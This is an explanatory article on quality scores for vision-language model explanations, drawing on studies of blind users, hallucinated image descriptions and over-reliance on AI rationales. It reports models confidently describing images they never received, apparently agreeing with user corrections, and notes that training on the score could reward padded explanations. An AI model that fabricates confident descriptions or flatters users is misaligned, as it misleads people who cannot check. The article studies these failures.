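# Quality scores for vision-language model explanations: judging when a stated rationale can be trusted

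## What a vision-language model's explanation is and what there is to trust in it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about the image. *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022) traces this task to the idea of a visual Turing test, in which a computer would have to answer any question about any picture well enough to pass for a person.

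Most of these models will also give reasons for an answer, called an explanation or rationale. This is a convenience for people who can see the picture, since they can settle most doubts by looking, but people who cannot see it have little else to go on. A fluent explanation can mislead them when the answer is wrong. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), published at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 conference, proposes ways to score explanations so that these readers have more than the prose to rely on.

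Blind and low-vision people are the clearest case. Starting in May 2011, a phone app called VizWiz let them photograph something, record a spoken question about it and get an answer. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) count 72,205 questions from 11,045 users over four years in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. People ask whether a foundation contains sunscreen, what the oven is set to, and what kind of pills they have. Such services relied largely on paid workers or volunteers, who could take minutes to reply. A VLM replies in seconds, but no human has looked at the photograph.

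He and colleagues also name people who work with a robot remotely, perhaps over a link too slow for live video, and people who supervise software agents, which are programs that work through web pages by reading the screen and clicking. These operators and supervisors lack bandwidth or time, but they could usually call up the image if a reply looked odd. A blind user would have to find a sighted person to check it.

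### The test questions, and how well current models see

Three collections of questions supply the evidence in *Believing without Seeing*, and many of the examples below come from them.

- A-OKVQA holds about 25,000 questions on everyday photographs, each with four answer options and three short human-written rationales. Answering takes common sense or knowledge of the world as well as a look at the picture.
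- VizWiz holds 31,173 questions from users of the phone application, with ten answers to each from crowd workers. The photographs are often blurred, dark or badly framed, and the workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable.
- MMMU-Pro is a hardened version of MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with charts, diagrams and maps among the images. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) gives the reason for the hardening: models that process only text could answer some of the original questions with no image at all.

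He and colleagues drew 500 questions from each dataset. They took only VizWiz questions that most crowd workers had not marked unanswerable. This makes scoring cleaner but removes cases such as photographs with a finger over the lens, a common problem for the people the scores are meant to help.

The models in those experiments (LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o) are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models perceive images much more accurately but still misread some. The most direct measurement comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models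 on them repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants of a question right on every repeated attempt. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. Only 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so image questions produce a disproportionate share of the errors.

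These percentages show that the best models still make errors on simple visual questions, and that a model can answer a question correctly and then fail a near copy of it. They don't estimate how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already failed in the spring of 2026, which raises the error rate, but their images are presumably cleaner than those a blind photographer takes, which would lower it.

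Harder tests give much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 basic visual abilities. On 61.8% of its counting questions, every model failed, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the best score for recognising text in images was 45.3%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models and attributes 53% of them to perception, most often a missed visual cue or a misidentified object or person. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models went wrong for the same reason, so a model used to check another's account of a picture may have the same blind spot.

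### Explanations written after the answer, and before it

A model can produce its reasons at two different moments. A post hoc explanation comes after the answer. To get post hoc explanations for A-OKVQA and VizWiz, He et al. first asked the model to answer with only a word or phrase, then gave it the question and its answer and asked it to explain its reasoning. They write this order as IQ → aE, where the image I and question Q are followed by the answer a and then the explanation E.

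A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, comes before the answer. For the harder MMMU-Pro questions, He and colleagues told the model to think step by step and put its chosen letter on the last line, which gives the order IQ → Ea.

The order matters because text can only influence what the model writes later, so a post hoc explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. He and colleagues hold that separating the two steps ensures that the rationale reflects the model's own line of thought. That seems too strong, because in the second step the model has an image, a question and an answer, and nothing in the procedure requires it to recover how it reached that answer. It could presumably just as fluently defend an answer that someone else had substituted.

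A reasoning trace could at least shape the answer, and there is evidence that writing one does change what models answer. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small VLMs judge whether an image would persuade viewers of a message such as "Make coffee at home". Asking for reasons first lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images) in three of the four models, by as much as 8.3 percentage points. But a change in the answer does not establish that the particular steps the model wrote produced it.

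### Five questions in one

He and colleagues open with an example that we will use throughout. A model is asked "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" and given the options morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The right answer is afternoon, but the model answers noon. It explains, roughly, that the sun is at its highest point, that a clock on the side of the building indicates the time of day, and that the lighting and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak.

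This sounds like careful observation to someone without the picture. The time on the clock would settle the question, but the explanation mentions only that there is a clock. The shadows do not show a sun at its peak.

A reader who asks "can I trust this?" is running together at least five questions, and they take different means to answer.

| Question | Usual name | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
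| Is the answer right? | Correctness | The image, or a known right answer |
| Does the explanation sound convincing? | Plausibility | The words alone |
| Is the explanation true of the image? | Visual Fidelity, as a score | The image |
| Does it single out this answer? | Contrastiveness, as a score | The words and the other possible answers |
| Does it reflect what drove the answer? | Faithfulness | The model itself, to rerun on altered inputs |

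A reader who has only the text can judge plausibility at once and, with some patience, notice that "a clock on the building" fits morning as well as noon. The reader cannot judge correctness, truth or faithfulness without help.

"Faithfulness" can mean two things here. He et al. describe Visual Fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the image, whereas most research on explanations uses "faithfulness" for the relation between an explanation and the model's decision process. An explanation can describe an image accurately without having played any part in the model's answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the second sense and distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and from utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

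The noon example shows that plausibility differs from correctness, because the explanation is convincing but the answer is wrong. Other cases from He and colleagues, all with answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, show how the remaining related concepts differ.

A model's explanation can be plausible and still be wrong. A VizWiz user asked what was in a bottle, and the model answered "spices". It explained that a person was probably seasoning food, perhaps preparing a meal or trying out blends. The bottle held bacon bits, and when a second model checked the explanation against the photograph, it confirmed only half of the details it was asked about.

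An explanation can be true without giving much support for the answer. Asked in another VizWiz question about the colour of a pair of pants, the model correctly said pink and explained that the man was wearing pink pajamas, an unusual choice for a casual setting. The checking model found nothing false in this, but if the word "pink" is hidden, the explanation gives no reason to prefer pink to blue, red or green. Lee and colleagues found a more consequential case. Shown a well-equipped kitchen, a model called the image persuasive for "Make coffee at home" because it contained a coffee machine. The machine was there, but people had judged the picture unpersuasive, and a coffee machine can appear in a dull advertisement as easily as in a good one.

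The last pair in the table is the hardest to tell apart. Asked what the white substance on some cupcakes was, with butter, mayo, ice cream and icing as the options, the model correctly chose icing. It explained that icing is a common topping for cupcakes and that the three cupcakes in the image had icing on them. This explanation is true and strongly favours icing over the alternatives, but a model could pick icing from that list without the photograph, using only the word "cupcakes". A reader cannot tell from the explanation whether the model used the picture. This is a practical concern because the work behind MMMU-Pro found that models can answer some visual questions without seeing the image. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) describe the problem in causal terms, noting that an explanation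 may sound convincing without reflecting the factors that produced the answer. To find out whether it does reflect them, someone has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes.

Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that these cases are not just curiosities, and that the good qualities of an explanation do not always occur together in practice. They measured separately whether the image supported a rationale's claims, whether the final decision agreed with the rationale, and whether the decision was sensitive to the visual evidence the rationale identified. After they trained models on more varied rationales, the first two measures improved, but there was a trade-off in sensitivity. Better predictions did not reliably bring more faithful reasoning either.

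### What a quality score is

Since the five questions have different answers, a single verdict of "good explanation" would hide most of what a reader needs. He and colleagues instead define a family of functions, one for each quality of interest. In their notation a quality score is

S_φ(E; I, Q, a, A) ∈ [0, 1]

where φ names the quality, E is the explanation, I the image, Q the question, a the model's answer and A the set of possible answers. The function returns a number from 0 to 1, and a higher number means that the explanation has more of the quality. In the noon example, E is the passage about the clock and the shadows, I the photograph, Q the question about the period of the day, a is "noon", and A contains morning, noon, afternoon and dawn.

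A particular score need not use every input. Visual Fidelity depends on the image but not on the rejected options, while Contrastiveness compares the options without using the image. An explanation full of invented details can therefore score well on Contrastiveness. Older scores, which researchers developed for text-only models, measure whether the explanation supports the answer, adds information or agrees with common sense, and they don't use the image either. If a question has no list of options, as in VizWiz, someone has to supply plausible wrong answers to compute Contrastiveness.

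The definition cannot use the right answer, because a blind user who already knew what was in the bottle would not be asking. The score is therefore not a probability of being right, even though it is on the same scale. A Visual Fidelity of 0.5 means that half of the details checked out, but answers with such explanations might be right nine times in ten or one time in ten. The only way to find out is to test the model on questions with known answers.

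## Why explanations persuade readers who cannot see the image

A model could have named the icing on the cupcakes without using the photograph, and its explanation would have read the same. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can go by asking leading models about images without sending any. The models still described an image most of the time.

### Describing an image that isn't there

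Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds, floor plans, crowds and licence plates. Every question presupposes an image, but the team sent only text. If a question could pass for general knowledge, such as "What phase is the moon in?", they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image. Otherwise, they sent the question with no other instructions. GPT-5 judged the replies. If a reply neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty, the team counted it as a "mirage", their word for a confident description of an image the model never received.

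The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The team then added the kind of instruction evaluators commonly use, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, and the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details are very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with correct textbook details for that tissue. The team also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model named diseases more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose photo of a mole had failed to upload could be told it showed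 melanoma, with no hint that anything had gone wrong.

The 60% figure may be slightly high, because GPT-5 checked only whether a reply admitted that the image was missing, and a few vague replies that described no image may have counted as mirages. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave better. Asadi and colleagues also saw the effect less often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that other developers use, which suggests that the apps have safeguards. But adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought the high rates back, and an assistive app built on another company's model would presumably use the programming interface.

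A model that invents a picture can still give the right answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard visual question benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

Some of that is luck, since one of the medical collections consists of yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get half of them right. But luck does not explain why GPT-5.1 scored about 48% on MMMU-Pro without images, compared with 76% with them. Random guessing would score at most 25%, and MMMU-Pro was designed to exclude questions that a text-only model could answer.

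Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot accept images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On test questions it had never seen, this model beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on patterns in how the questions and options were written. The team reports that its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. That comparison appears to rest on the team's own reading, and a blind test with radiologists would be more convincing.

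Careful reading cannot establish that a model used the image, because a model with no image can write the same kind of text. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and accuracy does go up when the images are provided. But the evidence that a model uses an image comes from comparing its behaviour with and without that image, and a reader who has only one explanation cannot make that comparison.

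When a blind user asks an everyday question such as "What is in this bottle?", the wording contains few clues to the answer, so a model that invents a description will probably answer wrongly most of the time. On a multiple-choice test, a model that invents a description often still answers correctly. Its explanation would sound equally confident in both cases.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

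An earlier experiment, *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), suggests that readers aren't sceptical of explanations even when they can see the image, which makes this problem more serious. The team gave three small models either colour images or greyscale copies, and kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so the missing colour was fairly clearly the cause of each error.

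The 160 participants always saw the colour version and did not know about the greyscale copies. Half saw only the model's answers, and the other half also saw explanations. All participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on how well it recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

Explanations raised readers' ratings of every ability, including colour, although Sieker and colleagues had expected readers to notice something wrong with the colours and rate that ability lower. For wrong answers, average ratings of overall competence rose from between 1.6 and 1.9 without explanations to between 1.9 and 2.2 with them. One reason is that the models kept using colour words. When asked what season it was, a model with a greyscale image answered "fall" because the trees were green and the grass was dry. Trees are usually green, but the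 image gave the model no colour information.

The shift is modest, and the ratings stayed low because participants could see that the answers were wrong. Readers without the image cannot see this, so the effect on them would probably be larger, though this experiment cannot show that. He et al. did test readers without the image, in a study more relevant to how a score should be displayed. Rating competence is also different from deciding to act on an answer.

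Studies that measure doctors' decisions show that people will follow bad advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists looked at mammograms and rated them alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

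Explanations have a poor record of helping doctors object to wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

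In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. With the system's help, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

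The problem cases are those where the physician had been right and the system was wrong. In these, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. Believing a wrong answer in this way is called a false acceptance, and physicians seem to have been persuaded here largely by the apparent evidence.

These counts are small, and the supporting citations were not assigned at random. A physician who was already wavering may have read the source generously. The result is uncomfortable because the cue was a sensible one to follow. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support in at least one citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Readers who learn from experience that supported answers are usually right will be least likely to question a wrong answer that comes with support.

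### When explanations do help

In other experiments, explanations helped people catch errors. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which more than 500 people decided whether to accept or reject a system's answers to factual questions. The system drew its answers from Wikipedia, and half of them were wrong. Some participants read the replies and others heard them, so the study is unusually relevant to people who use screen readers.

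Listeners who heard only the answer judged it correctly 57.2% of the time. Adding the system's confidence, which the team adjusted to match its real accuracy, raised this to 68.1%, and adding the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer raised it to 75.6%. That sentence also cut the share of wrong answers that listeners accepted from 40% to 34%. A full paragraph worked best for readers (77.6%), but listeners did much worse with it (70.4%), and most of them found it too long.

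People still accepted about a third of the wrong answers, and they tended to accept the same ones. In 60% to 65% of the errors, the evidence was plausible but irrelevant. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and gave a passage saying that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. The passage does not mention adoption, but it sounds like something that would accompany a right answer.

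Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a benefit in a task that involved images. In their study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with brief reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning.

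Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone and by 7.2 points compared with seeing only the diagnosis. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much as they did when they saw only the diagnosis. With the ranked list, they agreed with a wrong top choice in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

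Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the team looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this restriction also removed many of the cases where help could have made a difference.

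*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) supports the same conclusion. In it, 90 people predicted whether a system would answer correctly, and they were significantly better at predicting its failures when they saw explanations, most of which were highlighted regions of the image.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that would reconcile these results with the discouraging ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, if a program reports only that there is a way through a maze, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it highlights a path, you can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking takes seconds even though solving might take minutes, so a person can benefit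 from a program that is often wrong. On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the program found its answer.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 experimental results. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. The split is perhaps too clean, since Fok and Weld already knew the outcomes when they decided which explanations allowed verification. But the idea fits the two studies in which explanations of images helped people. The radiologists could check each step of the reasoning against the scan, and the people in Alipour and colleagues' study could look at the highlighted region.

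Readers who cannot see the image mostly cannot check a VLM's explanation, because they would have to check it against the image. Given the explanation "The shadows suggest the sun is at its peak," a sighted reader can look at the shadows, but a blind reader cannot. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check, and for these readers the output is about as hard to check as it can be.

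Readers who cannot see the image can sometimes check an explanation, depending on what it mentions. The owner of the bacon bits could not use the remark that a person was probably seasoning food. If the model had explained that the label said "smoked bacon", the owner could have opened the bottle and smelled it. An explanation can also contradict something the reader already knows. González and colleagues' listeners did well without seeing anything because the system gave them a sentence that somebody else had written. A VLM's account of a photograph normally contains no such outside material, and asking for more detail only produces more text from the same model.

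### How blind and low-vision people check answers now

Blind and low-vision people have found their own ways to deal with AI descriptions they cannot check by sight. For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use AI to describe images. One scans the barcode first and, if it comes up as beans, checks whether the AI also describes a can of beans. Another takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the object is a bottle after hearing "bottle" three times. A third stops using the app and calls a human volunteer if the app is behaving oddly and the task involves a document or money.

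The barcode is the best of these checks because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the picture. Repeated photographs help with glare or a bad angle, but a model that mistakes one product for another may well make the same mistake from every side. People also often compare answers from several apps. Two models that invent details tend to invent different ones, as with the kidney and the heart muscle, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models often fail on the same image for the same reason.

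Many users question the answer. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 conversations between 11 blind people and Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers follow-up questions. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the tag read $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers could not tell whether it had checked the image again or just agreed with the participant. An app that changes its answer just to agree with the user would accept wrong corrections too.

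The participant could ask that question only because he had some idea of what a dog bed costs. Another rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because she knew the salad couldn't be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, where they had no expectation to compare with the answer.

*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) found the same pattern in interviews with 19 users, and points out that people catch errors when they have background knowledge but need the tool most when they have none. The interviewees therefore took medical and financial questions to a person instead. That is sensible, but it requires knowing beforehand which questions are risky, and identifying a can of fruit doesn't seem risky. In a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg,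 Tang and colleagues, 2026), one respondent's app had identified canned pears as peaches. This mistake was harmless, but her husband is severely allergic to peaches, so the reverse mistake could have been dangerous.

Asking a sighted person remains the most reliable check, but people don't do it often. More than half of the survey's respondents rarely or never confirm a product description with anyone. Privacy is one likely reason, as most said they prefer to use only AI for personal matters. More than 45% would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. People noticed some errors only through their consequences, such as a lotion leaving a white cast on the skin or a course of medicine taking far too long to finish.

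Garg and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a prototype that recognised common foods. Its blind and low-vision users noticed only about half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts.

When an answer turns out to be wrong, users often blame themselves. Sakib and colleagues' interviewees attributed errors to poor lighting or a badly held camera, and one summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". A person who blames the photo will take another one and go on trusting the app's answers. The apps do little to show whether the photo was at fault, and only six of the 86 people in the survey felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough.

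Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of the products in clear pictures, 75% when the picture was blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed, and 69% when it had several flaws. Sighted people could still identify the product in every picture tested. The flaws explain why the models struggled, but they don't justify giving a confident wrong answer instead of asking for another photo.

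## Checking an explanation's claims against the image

Sighted people could identify the product in every one of those flawed photographs, and they could also check an explanation by comparing each claim with the photograph. Blind users usually receive answers with no sighted person nearby, so He and colleagues use a second model to check the claims. Their Visual Fidelity score is the share of an explanation's checkable claims that the second model confirms.

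### From an explanation to a score

The procedure has three steps.

1. A language model reads the question, the answer and the explanation, without the image. It writes yes-or-no questions about the visible details that the explanation mentions, worded so that "yes" means the detail is really there.
2. A verifier, which is itself a VLM, receives the image and one of these questions at a time and replies with a single word.
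3. The number of "yes" replies, divided by the number of questions, is the score.

In symbols, for K questions about an explanation E:

S_VF(E) = (number of questions answered "yes") / K

He and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the questions and to answer them. The verifier never receives the explanation, so persuasive wording cannot directly influence its answers.

The noon explanation from the first section scored 0.50. Two questions would be enough to produce that score. The answer to "Is there a clock on the side of the building?" is yes, and the answer to "Do the shadows show the sun at its highest point?" is no, so the image supports one of the two details.

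The check depends heavily on the questions. The instructions for writing them include an example in which a model's answer is that a person is wearing a helmet for safety, and its rationale is that the person is cycling on a busy street and helmets protect against head injuries. Two questions are acceptable: whether the person is wearing a helmet while riding a bicycle, and whether the street is busy with traffic. The instructions rule out five others, paraphrased here.

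| Rejected question | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Is the person worried about head injuries? | A photograph does not show intentions or worries |
| Does the helmet suggest a very safety-conscious person? | It calls for inference about character |
| Is there any sign that the helmet is for safety? | It tests the answer itself, not a detail |
| Is the person wearing a safety vest? | The explanation never mentions a vest |
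| Is the person not wearing sunglasses? | It asks about an absence |

The question writer must also avoid asking about the same detail twice, because a repeated detail would count twice.

The most important rule is that the verifier checks only the supporting details, not the answer, so that the score measures the explanation. If the verifier had to determine whether the photograph shows noon, it would be answering the original question again, and the score would only show whether the two answers matched.

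The formula needs at least one question, but an explanation that mentions nothing visible produces none (K = 0). The score's designer has to decide what to show in that case, and "nothing to check" would be more accurate than a score of 0 or 1.

Researchers were comparing text with pictures piece by piece well before VLMs explained their answers. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, trace the measurement of invented objects to CHAIR, a 2018 metric, and POPE, a 2023 method that asks a model questions such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" He and colleagues name VIFIDEL, a 2019 measure of the visual fidelity of image descriptions, as a forerunner. The method most like Visual Fidelity is probably FaithScore, from 2024. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, describe it as splitting an output into small facts and using a trained model to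 judge whether the image supports each one. They also point out that caption metrics typically need a list of the objects in the picture. Visual Fidelity needs neither such a list nor any training, so it works on unlabelled photographs.

### How reliable the checking is

The score can be wrong if a verification question is poorly grounded or if the verifier answers it incorrectly. To measure how often this happens, He and colleagues asked three expert annotators to review 210 verification questions generated from 50 A-OKVQA explanations and 50 VizWiz explanations. The annotators judged 95.2% of the questions to be well grounded in the explanation and the image. When a question could be answered from the image, the verifier's answer was correct 95.0% of the time.

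These are good results, but 210 questions for 100 explanations is only about two per explanation. With two questions, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one wrong reply changes it by 0.5. If errors are independent, a 5% error rate per reply means about one explanation in ten gets at least one wrong reply.

The 95.0% accuracy also combines results for true and false claims. If most claims in the sample were true, a verifier that accepted nearly every claim would still look accurate. A reader who cannot see the image mainly needs to know how often the verifier detects a false claim, which overall accuracy does not show.

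In a second test, two experts, one of them an author of the paper, judged whether the details in 100 explanations were consistent with the image, and He and colleagues compared these judgements with the scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.68 between the two experts, 0.51 between the score and one expert, and 0.49 between the score and the other.

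Part of that shortfall probably comes from how the score was compared with the experts' judgments. The experts were instructed to pass an explanation only if it mentioned visible details and all of them were right, but the team counted an automatic score of 0.5 or higher as a pass. An explanation with one true and one false detail would therefore pass on the automatic score, though a careful expert would fail it. The noon explanation is one example, and there must be others because there were about two questions per explanation. Requiring a score of 1 would have matched the experts' instructions better.

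He and colleagues also tried two much smaller models in place of GPT-4o as the verifier. They measured the gap between the average score on right answers and the average score on wrong ones. Across six combinations of dataset and answering model, this gap averaged 0.109 with GPT-4o, 0.061 with Gemma-3n-E4B and 0.154 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The team's conclusion that the score is stable across verifiers seems generous, since the largest average gap is two and a half times the smallest, and with Gemma the gap turned slightly negative for GPT-4o's answers on VizWiz. More usefully, the largest verifier was not the best. Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced a wider gap than GPT-4o in five of the six combinations, so it is worth testing a smaller verifier before paying for a bigger one.

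### Reasoning traces

Reasoning traces need a different procedure because many of their sentences do not describe the image. Uppaal and colleagues give an example in which a model has to decide which of two diagrams shows a solution with more solute. In four sentences, the model states its plan, counts five particles in solution A, counts four in solution B, and concludes that the answer is A. Only the two counts can be checked against the image.

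Uppaal and colleagues use a VLM as a judge. The judge first describes the image briefly, then goes through the trace sentence by sentence and labels each one as perception or reasoning. It gives perception sentences a second label, faithful or unfaithful to the image, and leaves this blank for reasoning sentences. The result is the Unfaithful Perception Rate:

UPR = (unfaithful perception sentences) / (all perception sentences)

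In the example, one of the two counts is wrong, so the rate for that trace would be 0.5. The trace's last sentence depends on the miscount, but it is a reasoning step, so it does not add to the rate. Uppaal and colleagues calculate the rate over a whole dataset, but the same fraction could serve as a score for a single trace.

This differs from Visual Fidelity in two ways. The unit is a sentence, so one wrong detail makes a sentence unfaithful even if three others are correct. The judge also reads the entire trace when deciding, and good writing may sway its decision for the same reasons it sways people. Having the judge describe the image first is meant to keep its decision based on what the image shows.

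To test whether judge models agree with people, the team had two people and four judge models each count the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in 300 traces. The traces came from a model with seven billion parameters (7B) answering questions about mathematics, science and natural images. The table shows the intraclass correlation between each judge's counts and the human counts, where 1 means identical counts. The team considers anything above 0.6 acceptable.

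| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Good judges reliably distinguished perception from reasoning, but they were less accurate at deciding whether a perception was right, which is what matters to a reader. Asking the best judge to describe the image first raised its agreement on unfaithful steps only from 0.66 to 0.69, and asking it to justify its labels as well lowered the figure to 0.65. Differences this small could easily be noise.

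The human annotators were among the paper's authors, and the comparison covers only the number of unfaithful steps. If a judge and a person each flagged one sentence, they would agree perfectly on this measure even if the person flagged the right sentence and the judge flagged the wrong one. The correlations therefore support using the rate to compare models more strongly than they support telling a user that a particular sentence is false.

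Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) set judges a harder task in *MMErroR*. They gave 12 VLMs 1,997 reasoning traces, each with one planted error, and asked whether the error was a misread image, a misunderstood question, misapplied outside knowledge or faulty reasoning. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, chose correctly 66.65% of the time, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. When the models first had to decide whether there was an error, the best result fell to 61.39%.

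A model that notices an error but names the wrong kind gets no credit, so these figures may understate how well models detect errors. But all the traces contain errors, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a judge would reject a sound one. A judge that raised many false alarms would lead readers to reject good answers or ignore its warnings.

Knowing the kind of error does seem useful. Shi and colleagues gave models the flawed traces for 200 of the questions and asked them to answer those questions. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview got 82.5% right with the trace alone, 84.0% when told which step was wrong, and 90.5% when told the kind of error.

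Asking a judge for one overall grade is simpler than labelling sentences or writing questions, but the judge can miss many errors. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading VLMs as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by planting errors in good outputs and checking whether the grade dropped. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the errors, and they did worst when grading a single output rather than comparing it with another. Sometimes a judge described the error in its comments but left the grade unchanged. This cannot happen with Visual Fidelity, because every "no" automatically lowers the score.

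### What a high score can hide

Even a perfect verifier would leave some problems, because they follow from the way Visual Fidelity counts.

Trivial claims can raise the score. Suppose the noon explanation had also included three true details: there is a building, the photograph was taken outdoors and the sky is visible. Four of the five details would then be correct, and the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the answer and the claim about the sun would still be wrong. The rule against duplicates does not prevent this, because the details are all different. Training a model to earn high scores would therefore reward it for padding its explanations.

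A related problem is that a short explanation can score a perfect 1 with almost nothing in it to check, as the one about the pink pajamas did. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell one confirmed detail from ten, so it would help to show the number of questions as well.

The score also does not account for what an explanation leaves out. The noon explanation does not include the time shown on the clock, and the instructions forbid questions about details the explanation does not mention. If the model had dropped its remark about the sun and kept its mention of the clock, the explanation could have scored 1 even though the model still answered noon. He and colleagues address this gap with their other score, Contrastiveness.

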